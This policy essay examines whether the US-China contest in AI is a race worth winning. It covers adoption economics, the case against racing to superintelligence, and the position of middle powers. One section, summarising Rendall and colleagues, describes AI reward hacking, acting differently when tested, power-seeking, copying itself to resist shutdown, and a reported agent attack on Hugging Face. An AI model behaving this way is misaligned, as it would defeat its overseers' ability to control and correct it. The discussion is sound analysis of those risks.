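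"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption, in which people and firms change how they work. New models can appear every few months without adoption speeding up much. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, because one central engine still drove every machine through shafts and belts. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit the work.

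Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool performed well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it on real patients. A hospital that has seen this happen has good reason to test the next tool slowly, even if the underlying model is very capable.

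The number of users can overstate how much people use AI for work. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

### Wang's "AI future"

Dan Wang, a research fellow at the Hoover Institution who writes about Chinese technology, objects to the word "race" for the same reason. In his annual letter for 2025, which Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes, he says the United States and China need to "win the AI future" instead. He accepts that American models are better, but he expects Chinese companies to follow closely even if an American one builds superintelligence. The United States would then lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless its advantage was decisive at once. He thinks that to come out ahead, the United States has to build more power stations, revive manufacturing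 and work out how to get companies and workers to use AI.

In response to the comparison with the bomb, Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute points out that being first mattered enormously in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb before the United States. It is less clear that being second or even fourth made much difference in the Cold War. So the value of being first depends partly on whether AI turns out to be a super-weapon and partly on which of those conflicts the present rivalry resembles.

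Wang has since changed his mind about who is likely to win. He used to think China was better placed in the long run because it had the electricity, the researchers and a more coordinated effort to put AI into its economy, and lacked only chips. In The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, he writes that the gap in compute is still widening and that Chinese chips are at least a decade from competing with the best American ones. Beijing adds to the shortage by pressing its companies to buy domestic chips. Chinese entrepreneurs also fear their government, and the economy is weak.

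He still sees trouble for the United States, because China continues to build power stations much faster and candidates who campaigned against data centres won Senate or governor's races in states including Texas and Ohio.

Wang's change of mind reveals a complication for the view that adoption matters more than being first. Serving models takes chips, as training them does, so a country short of chips will adopt AI more slowly, however willing its firms are to use it.

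### How this shrinks the value of winning

A follower can benefit from AI without leading by buying access to the leader's models, copying them, or adapting a cheaper one. RAND (2026) puts the cost of Chinese models at one-sixth to one-fourth that of their American rivals. Companies in the leading country can also use a follower's models. Airbnb, an American company, uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*.

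A follower could gain more from AI than the leader by using it more widely. Suppose the leader's model saves 30% of the time on each task where people use it, but they use it for only 10% of the country's work, so the country saves 3% of its working time. If the follower's model saves only 25% but people use it for 15% of the work, the follower saves 3.75%. The leader would save more by matching the follower's adoption (4.5%) than by improving its model until it saved 40% per task (4%).

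Bottlenecks shrink the gap further. Suppose AI can do half the steps in bringing a new product to market, while the other half wait for permits, trained staff or a connection to the power grid. The leader's AI does its half 100 times as fast as people used to, and the follower's does it 10 times as fast. The leader then brings the product to market 1.98 times as fast as before and the follower 1.82 times as fast. The leader is only 9% faster overall, even though its AI is ten times as fast, because neither country can speed up the waiting.

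So the value of winning, L − F, may be small even if AI makes everyone much richer. Countries could still end up far apart, as the United States and Germany once did, because some adopt AI better than others. But adopting AI well is less of a contest, because a government that trains more technicians raises its own country's income without lowering anyone else's. It also doesn't have to reach any particular level of AI first.

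Danzig's point that a country can profit from a short lead before it ends also fits this view. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) makes a similar case for AI-driven breakthroughs in general, provided the government has people and procedures to turn a discovery into something useful before rivals do. A lead would then be worth most to a country already good at adoption.

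### China's AI+ policy

China has made adoption an explicit national goal. In August 2025 it published an action plan called AI Plus. The plan sets targets of 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to a Foreign Policy article that the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika reported in Russian. It is unclear what counts as penetration. If owning a phone with an AI assistant does, China could hit the targets with little change in its factories.

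The Chinese government hopes that AI will raise industrial productivity, make up for an ageing population and spread Chinese technical standards abroad. Since 2020 it has officially treated data as a factor of production, like land or labour, and it wants firms to process the data from factories and logistics networks. Small specialised models, well behind the frontier, can do much of this work. But Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about reaching AGI.

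China's results in adopting AI are mixed so far. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, the press reported that state companies, hospitals and local governments were rushing to install its model. Within months, analysts found that much of this adoption was shallow, because many institutions had bought a stand-alone machine with the model preinstalled and had not connected it to their other software. Deloitte and HKU's *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), a survey of just over 100 senior executives in mainland China and Hong Kong, also describes uneven results, although most of the executives plan to spend more. Nearly half of them came from firms with over 5,000 employees, so the survey shows little about small firms, which are usually the slowest to adopt new technology.

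China looks strongest in physical industry. In 2024 it had about 2.03 million factory robots in operation and the United States about 394,000, according to CSIS. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) summarises a RAND study that found Chinese AI developers more concentrated in robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing and energy, and American ones in software, healthcare, scientific research and cybersecurity. The robots are not a result of AI+, since China had installed them before the plan existed. China also has several times as many factory workers, so its lead in robots per worker is much smaller than five to one. Ding also used a per-worker measure for American machinery in 1907.

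### Which country is ahead in adoption

Many Western commentators assume that China is winning on adoption. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead, and Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, said in October that it was many steps ahead in putting AI into the real economy. In November 2026 an article in Foreign Affairs, which Minval carried in Russian, argued instead that the United States has a decisive advantage in adoption.

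CSIS compares a survey by the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research with others by McKinsey and Microsoft. Their results conflict, so surveys don't settle the question.

| Survey | What it counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
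| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

Even in the SAS survey, American organisations were slightly ahead in fully implementing AI. Microsoft's percentages imply about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States. But the percentage of people using AI matters more for productivity, or output per worker, and the United States leads China comfortably on that measure. In figures Microsoft released in January 2026, the United States ranked 24th in the world, at 28.3%, while the United Arab Emirates came first with 64% and Singapore second with 60.9%, according to The Scaffold's *24th place*. Neither country is known for building frontier models, which fits the claim that followers can adopt quickly. However, nobody expects either to dominate the world economy, so a high rate of use is not enough to make a country powerful.

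The Foreign Affairs article relies less on surveys than on evidence about what firms need before they can adopt AI. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. Small Chinese hospitals that tried to use DeepSeek found they had no system that could collect the data it needed, and many rural ones still kept patient records on paper. In the United States, 95% of doctors use electronic records. American universities also work more closely with industry than Chinese ones do. China awarded about 50,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2022, compared with 34,000 in the United States, but many more American universities than Chinese ones employ someone who publishes at the leading AI conferences.

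The article also challenges admirers of AI+. "Global cooperation" is one of the plan's priorities, so local officials who follow the plan closely may move money away from uses that already work, such as healthcare. Beijing's preference for state companies and chosen champions can also keep poor products on the market that other firms don't want to buy.

This is good evidence about the conditions for adoption but weaker evidence about adoption itself. Some of it is old. The cloud rankings date from 2022, and the figures on joint research between universities and companies date from 2015 to 2019. The gap may also be closing. Ding's 2024 essay reported 159 American universities with an AI researcher of that kind and 29 Chinese ones, while the Foreign Affairs article has 150 and 38. The Economist's *China and America are racing to develop the best AI* (2025) adds that comparing spending on software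 may exaggerate the American lead, because a dollar buys much more AI in China.

The United States is probably ahead in using AI in offices and hospitals, and China in factories, but AI has not yet raised national productivity much in either country. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, found that 69% of firms used AI but that the effects on employment and productivity were still small. PwC's *Empowered by Intelligence, Bound for Innovation* (2026), which draws on a survey of 1,217 companies worldwide, found that many heavy users had no measurable return and that a small group of firms captured most of the value.

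### If AI can do the adopting

The main reply is that a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike electricity, could install itself. It could learn a company's software, clean up its data, write the missing programs and train the staff. Wang recalls someone at a San Francisco party telling him that nobody needs to worry about the future of manufacturing any more, "because AI will solve it for us". He was not persuaded, but the remark has a serious argument behind it.

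Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness predicts AI systems that firms can take on like remote employees, without redesigning their work around them. These systems may arrive before most firms finish adopting the weaker models, in which case the economic effect would come suddenly. If he is right, we can't predict later gains from the small ones in today's surveys.

The earlier new-product example shows how this would affect the value of winning. If AI does a share s of the steps k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − s) + s/k). In the table, the leader's AI always works at 100 times human speed and the follower's at 10 times, and only the share of steps that AI can do changes.

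| Share of steps AI can do | Leader's speed-up | Follower's speed-up | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 1.8 times | 1.1 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 5.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 9.2 times | 5.5 times |
| 100% | 100 times | 10 times | 10 times |

Having better AI helps a country little while people and institutions still do half the work. Once AI does almost all of it, nearly the whole difference between the two countries' AI shows up in their results. National strengths such as technical colleges and business software would also matter less, because AI could make up for their absence. A country's position would then depend mostly on the quality of its models and the number of chips it had to run them.

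Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that many bottlenecks aren't caused by a shortage of intelligence. An AI system could digitise a rural hospital's paper records, but it couldn't license itself to treat patients or accept legal liability for their deaths. Researchers running clinical trials would still have to wait to see whether patients recover. This argument is convincing for medicine and power grids, but less so for software, advertising or design, where a new company could run on AI from its first day and take customers from older firms that were slow to change.

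National productivity figures won't show which side is right any time soon, because both sides expect them to be low at first. A better measure is the delay between when a model can do a job reliably in tests and when ordinary firms use it for that job. Firms with paper records and no software engineers are the best test. If their delay falls from years to months, and AI systems do most of the installation, the bottlenecks are easing and being at the frontier matters more than Ding's history suggests. If models keep improving quickly but these firms still need years and a team of specialists, the comparison with electricity holds.

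Comparing firms that use the best model with similar firms that use a year-old model would also help. If both groups do about equally well, a country that is a year behind loses very little. If the firms with the newer model do much better, and their lead grows with each release, even countries that adopt AI well will lose a lot by being second.

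## The case that nobody wins a race to superintelligence

Some opponents of racing agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could dominate the world, but they doubt that a country that built it in a hurry would control it. On this view, a hurried win is worth less the more powerful the AI is, because the winner is less likely to control it.

That doesn't follow automatically, since more powerful AI is also a bigger prize. Suppose, as in the earlier dominance example, that the winner gets 60 if it keeps control of its AI and the loser gets nothing. With an 80% chance of keeping control, the winner can expect 48. If more powerful AI doubles the prize to 120, but a hurried developer has only a 30% chance of keeping control, the winner can expect 36. So the claim is true only if the chance of keeping control falls by a larger factor than the prize grows.

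Even then the winner expects 36 and the loser nothing, so a country already in a race should still want to win it. The argument is against having the race, because if each country could expect 50 by taking its time, both would be foolish to enter a race with even odds, where each could expect 18.

### Being overtaken and losing control

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three dangers for a country that tries to build superintelligence first: a rival might overtake it, the race might start a war, or humanity might lose control of whatever the winner builds. War is a danger partly because rivals might attack a project rather than let it finish.

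They say little about being overtaken except that at most one country can win and it might not be the United States. But this danger counts against racing even if control is no problem. Suppose the winner is certain to get the full 60, the loser gets nothing, and the United States can expect 50 if nobody races. Starting a race then benefits the United States only if its chance of winning is better than five in six. The people who most want an American lead don't sound that confident. Anthropic put the lead at several months, and Aschenbrenner thought spies could wipe it out. This calculation assumes that China won't race unless the United States does. If China will race anyway, the United States can't get the 50 by holding back.

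Rendall and colleagues give much more space to loss of control. Companies train AI partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour its trainers want. The reward only approximates what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. A model that behaves well in training could have any of several goals, because different goals can produce the same behaviour there. It may act differently once it is in real use, and the newest models can often detect when someone is testing them. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already break rules knowingly.

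A superintelligence could be dangerous without being hostile. Power, resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal would have reason to seek all three. People might not be able to switch it off, since it could copy itself to other computers or persuade them to leave it running.

None of this establishes how likely the danger is. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. In a survey the same year, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But a system can seek power without being superintelligent, and it can fail to gain it.

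The link between racing and loss of control is easier to defend than any estimate of the risk. A race leaves less time for safety research and draws money and people away from it. It also makes companies more secretive and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Developers will disagree about what is safe, and if any of them can go ahead alone, the least cautious one decides for everybody. A 2020 survey counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects presumably couldn't afford to train a frontier model now, so the number of developers who matter is much smaller.

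Aschenbrenner sees the same danger but concludes that a careful country needs a lead so that it has time to pause. Rendall and colleagues answer that his plan needs several things to go right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept American terms or lose a war that did tolerable damage. The United States would have to avoid dictatorship at home once it held a monopoly. Its government would also have to want to use the lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

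Those are good objections to the plan, but they don't refute the general point that a careful leader is safer than a careless one. That point supports having a lead, which is different from hurrying. For example, a country could restrict a rival's access to chips without relaxing its own safety rules or speeding up its own companies. The rival might still see the restrictions as part of a race and speed up in response.

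### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) try to refute the case for racing using two of its advocates' own assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage over countries without it. The second is that governments know this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Without these assumptions there is little reason to race. If AI improved armies only gradually, rivals could keep up, and if rivals didn't understand what was at stake, they wouldn't be racing.

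They then argue that the military assumption makes loss of control both more likely and worse. It would be worse because a system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the country that built it. This is partly right, but the system would presumably defeat China's forces with American weapons, networks and operators. If it acted against its owners, it would have to do without their help or get it by deceit. So a system that could defeat a rival couldn't necessarily defeat its owner, although this becomes more likely as the owner hands more of its army and economy over to AI.

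A race to superintelligence makes loss of control more likely because a decisive advantage requires very fast progress. The leader's AI has to beat every rival's army and AI at once, and if progress were slow, rivals would catch up or intervene. Fast progress leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and methods that worked on weaker models may fail on stronger ones.

Anthropic and RAND describe a slower route, in which a lead compounds over years. Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to end in military dominance, because rivals would anticipate it and the gains would spread across borders. If it did end in dominance, developers would have longer to work on control, and the argument about speed would be much weaker.

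Katzke and Futerman also claim more than they show. They say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, but then conclude that the military assumption makes its probability high. Their reasoning shows only that the probability would be higher than with slow progress. If the risk rose from 1% to 5%, for example, a frightened government might still accept it.

Even if the control methods worked, the people in charge of the system could use it to overturn their own democracy, as Amadori and colleagues also warn. A race increases this danger because a fast, secret project leaves little room for public oversight. Katzke and Futerman treat war, loss of control and the end of democracy as barriers that a winner must get past one after another. A country with an 80% chance of getting past each would have only about a 50% chance of getting past all three.

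A rational government might still go ahead, as one of their examples shows. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which could end humanity. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one instead. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, so it prefers the 10% risk and builds.

This depends heavily on treating conquest as equal to extinction. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, and Chinese dominance would be a fraction d as bad as extinction. The expected loss from holding back is then 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9d), while the expected loss from building is 0.1. Building is better only if d is above about 0.44. People disagree sharply about this fraction. When the physicist Arthur Compton discussed whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, he said it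 would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

The result also depends on the 20% figure. If an agreement could bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%, holding back would be better even for a government that considered conquest as bad as extinction.

Advocates of racing can escape the trap by giving up the claim that superintelligence would be decisive, but that claim is the main reason to race. In a LessWrong post for Convergence Analysis, the research group where Katzke works, Mateusz considers what happens if governments race and then find that superintelligence isn't decisive. Both sides could end up with far more dangerous weapons but still be unable to dominate each other, much as in the Cold War. The United States might come out ahead of China and still be less safe than before the race.

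### Whether control may prove tractable

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a similar case about AGI. It addresses the more hopeful view that researchers may find ways to control advanced AI and that faster progress may help them. Researchers can't be sure that methods tested on weak models will work on strong ones, so they need strong models to study. AI systems might also do much of the safety research themselves. OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher of about human ability and use it to align more powerful systems, but it disbanded the team responsible in 2024.

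Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that speed reduces the amount of safety work done at each stage. If racing doubles the pace of progress, stronger models replace each generation twice as quickly, and researchers have half as long to learn from it. This is true if time is what limits the work. A developer that goes through a stage in six months instead of twelve could do as much safety research by assigning twice as many people and chips to it. In a close race it would probably assign fewer, because chips used for safety can't be used to get ahead. So the hopeful view is more convincing for a developer with a comfortable lead than for one with a rival close behind.

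They also point out that much safety research helps only developers who can stop. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as an AI's capability stays below the level its developer knows how to handle. Tests for dangerous abilities or hidden goals can show that a new model is about to pass that level, but this is of little use to a developer that can't delay the model.

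Better control of AI would also leave several other dangers in place. Their list of possible catastrophes, by which they mean events at least as bad as 100 million deaths, has five entries:

- a takeover by AI with the wrong goals
- deliberate misuse by whoever controls the AI
- a war to stop a rival from getting it
- a series of disruptions that wears society down until it collapses
- a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do as they are told

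Of the five, only the takeover is mainly an alignment problem. If each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23%.

That total would not measure how much risk racing adds, because some of the risk exists at any pace. People could gradually hand power to AI even if every developer was careful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more convincingly that the remedies for most of these dangers are political. Legislatures and treaty negotiators need time, and a better model won't speed them up much.

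### Whether a country can afford to hold back

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do so safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped lay the foundations of modern AI. An obvious objection is that if only some countries obeyed the ban, they would give the lead to a rival that didn't.

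Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this objection seriously. They think advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. They revise that analysis in three steps. The numbers are what one country gets in each situation.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
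|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but the ranking is enough to show that the case for restraint depends on the last step. In the third row, racing is never worse than holding back. It gives the same 3 if the rival holds back and a better result if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should race. The last step changes this by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation would reduce the dangers.

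If we take the final numbers literally, a country should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman also conclude that each country does best by copying the other, which is called a trust dilemma. Their illustrative numbers make mutual restraint ten times as good as a mutual race, which lowers the threshold to about 11%. Neither paper derives its numbers from evidence, so we can't tell from them how much trust the United States and China would need.

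*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Dung co-wrote this paper, "Against racing to AGI" and the triple-risk paper, so the three are not independent judgments.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. They decline to say whether a country should race if its rival were certain to. They therefore answer the claim that a race is inevitable, but offer little guidance to a government that thinks its rival is 80% likely to race.

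Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because they think an agreement could work with imperfect inspections, as long as these gave each side enough confidence to make holding back worthwhile. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to find, since it would need enormous data centres and would be separate from the civilian economy. They admit it would be harder to find if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less compute.

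The data centres are hard to hide, but it is doubtful that inspectors could separate work on superintelligence from work on commercial AI. A company can train a superintelligence on the same kind of chips, and perhaps in the same buildings, as the models it sells. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to know what the company was training and how capable the model was, which could expose commercial and military secrets.

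There is also a gap between Katzke and Futerman's assumptions and their conclusion. A government needs to believe only in the prize to race, but to hold back it must also believe in the danger and think that its rival does too. Katzke and Futerman expect rational governments to infer the danger from the prize, but Trump wants the prize and calls warnings about AI safety a hoax.

Countries can take some useful steps without trusting each other or halting AI development. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country would want a rival to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods of preventing this. But a method for making AI follow instructions may also make it a better product or weapon.

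### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The US government has much less reason to hurry if China is not trying to build superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks China isn't. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

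Beijing's published plans mostly support him. The AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to a Transformer article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, which draws on a paper the two wrote with others. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a serious state project to build AGI would need.

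Chinese scientists also disagree about the route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think AGI will need a body that can interact with the physical world. A government that followed their advice would spend more on robots and less on ever-larger language models.

Some Chinese companies have bigger ambitions. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a starting point and superintelligence as the goal. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they want to build AGI. These are company plans, not national ones, but American companies were pursuing AGI for years before anyone in Washington proposed a Manhattan Project for it.

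Transformer argues that Chinese companies invest only a fraction of what Western ones do. It compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. This comparison may overstate the gap, because Alibaba and ByteDance can fund AI from their other businesses.

It is also hard to tell whether China lacks interest in superintelligence or only lacks chips, because a country short of compute would emphasise efficiency and adoption either way. China's behaviour once it has more chips would be better evidence. If Beijing leaves them spread across industry, Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right, but if it concentrates them in one or two laboratories, the shortage was probably holding it back.

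In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that anyone was in a real race to AGI. They pointed out that governments were investing little in frontier models, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many companies published their models' weights. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. Low government spending is weak evidence against a race, since American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. These companies also compete with each other, so they might keep hurrying even if China dropped out.

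Ó hÉigeartaigh also argues that talk of a race may create one. American companies had reasons to encourage such talk. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, calls the idea of an arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it helps them win government support.

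Some of the talk of a race came from people with nothing to sell. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how general worries about the misuse of AI turned, around 2021 and 2022, into a fear that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, blames people who warned about AI's dangers. He argues that their claims that language models would soon change the world helped convince the White House that such models were vital to the nation's survival. Papers that argue against racing could have the same effect, because readers may remember the description of superintelligence as a decisive weapon but forget the warning that came with it.

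Some evidence suggests that talk of a race also matters in China. When the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said its opening line about a race for global dominance made life harder for people in China who wanted safety rules. Mateusz points to a larger precedent, the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union built after the United States had shown what the weapon could do.

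Still, the claim that talk of a race creates one is hard to reconcile with the claim that China isn't racing. American officials and companies have talked about an AI race since about 2017, and the United States has restricted China's access to chips since 2022. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about Beijing's priorities, this has not yet provoked China into a race to superintelligence. The loop of talk and restrictions that Liu and Widder describe has so far produced a contest over chips and models. It could yet produce a race to superintelligence, because the specific claim that the first country to get there would dominate the rest became prominent in Washington only in 2024, and Beijing has had little time to respond.

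## Countries outside the race and the question of who bears the risks

Most countries can't join the race because they lack the companies, chips and money to build frontier models, but their governments still treat the contest as important. The value of winning, L − F, doesn't capture their stakes because it compares coming first with coming second, and they don't expect to do either. The stakes for a country like Brazil or Kenya are how much of AI's benefit would reach it under either winner, what it would have to give up in return, and how much danger the two rivals will create while competing.

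### Dependence on foreign models and chips

In June 2026, America's allies learned how quickly they could lose access to frontier models. Anthropic had just offered Claude Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The administration also blocked the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but later lifted both restrictions. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy et al. (2026) see the episode as a reminder that much of the world can use frontier AI only while Washington allows it.

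France's president, Emmanuel Macron, was glad that American officials recognised how dangerous frontier models could be, but he called their response "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* (2026). A ministry in Paris or Tokyo would have had trouble telling whether Washington wanted to protect everyone or to keep an advantage, and would have lost access to the model in either case.

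How much a country loses when this happens depends on the next-best model it can get. Winter-Levy and his colleagues call the gap between the best systems and the cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". Suppose a country's hospitals could cut their annual costs by 100 units with the best model and by 90 with a free one. Losing the best model would cost them at most 10, so its maker couldn't charge more than that. If the free model saved only 20, losing the best one could cost them up to 80, and its maker could charge nearly that much. At that price, the hospitals would have excellent AI, but most of the gain would go to an American company's shareholders. The US government would also have a much stronger threat to use in a dispute over trade or defence.

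The Carnegie paper describes four possible futures, which differ in the speed of progress and the size of the frontier premium. In "Chokepoint World," progress is fast and the premium is large. American companies learn to prevent distillation, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and security agencies push to restrict models with cyber and military abilities far beyond those of Mythos. This is close to the good outcome in Anthropic's 2028 scenarios, but seen from a country that the United States may or may not count as a friend.

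Countries that own data centres depend on American chips, and the US government attaches conditions to those too. It tightened its export rules again in November 2026. AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* reports that the new rules also target Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres in third countries. Owners of those data centres may lose some of their best customers over a dispute that doesn't involve their own governments.

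A war over AI would also affect countries with no hope of winning the contest. If one side tried to stop the other by cutting off its supply of chips, Taiwan's chip factories would be an obvious target. Countries further away would lose trade and their own supply of chips. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely such a war is, but a small country's AI policy would do little to change the likelihood.

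In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. He was writing after Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, a meeting he found chilling even though they agreed on nothing significant.

### What middle powers are trying

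Middle powers are countries such as Canada, Australia and South Korea, which have large or advanced economies but can't match the United States or China in AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that together they could keep a meaningful choice of technology, though none of them can alone.

So far they have mostly tried different things. Some governments are paying for sovereign AI, meaning models or data centres under their own control. A national model doesn't have to be the best in the world to be useful. In the hospital example, raising the quality of the fallback from 20 to 60 would halve the potential harm from a cut-off. But if the model runs on Nvidia chips, the country still depends on the United States, for hardware instead of software.

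Winter-Levy and his colleagues prefer that middle powers hold a position in the supply chain that others can't easily do without. They think this would help in nearly every future they consider, and would help most in the futures that are worst for middle powers. Taiwan began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone could know how much the industry would matter. A country that starts now may likewise wait decades for its leverage, and leverage doesn't guarantee independence. The Netherlands has ASML, but it still came under American pressure over the company's sales of chipmaking machines to China.

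The richest allies can also negotiate for access. At their summit in Évian in June, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let other countries use advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Such a scheme could restore some of the security that Japan or Italy lost that month. It would not help countries that Washington didn't trust or hadn't considered.

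Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Britain and Norway agreed in November to work together on compute, defence, AI security and international governance, as the UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues for cooperation by pointing to earlier cyber crises, in which middle powers did better together than apart. But sharing warnings about attacks costs much less than building a frontier model together, so success in those crises is only weak evidence that middle powers could jointly build one.

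The most visible joint effort by countries outside the race is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published on 21 September. Finland and Norway led it, and leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the start. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

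Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because AI's risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). The signatories, which include Germany, Kenya, Kazakhstan, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, have little in common on AI except that none of them controls the companies they want to regulate.

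The main weakness of the call for global oversight of frontier AI is that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among its first signatories. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) also points out that the text neither binds anyone nor creates an agency. South Korea, which supplies much of the memory for AI chips, was missing too. The signatories do include at least one country that the frontier companies can't do without, the Netherlands, but the call doesn't threaten to withhold anything.

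The leading powers are more willing to sign statements that commit them to less. Earlier in 2026, the United States and China both endorsed a declaration at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It states that AI will reach its full potential only if everyone shares in the benefits (The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*). In total, 91 countries and international organisations eventually endorsed it. The declaration is voluntary and non-binding (CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*), so it is hard to say what either superpower gave up by signing.

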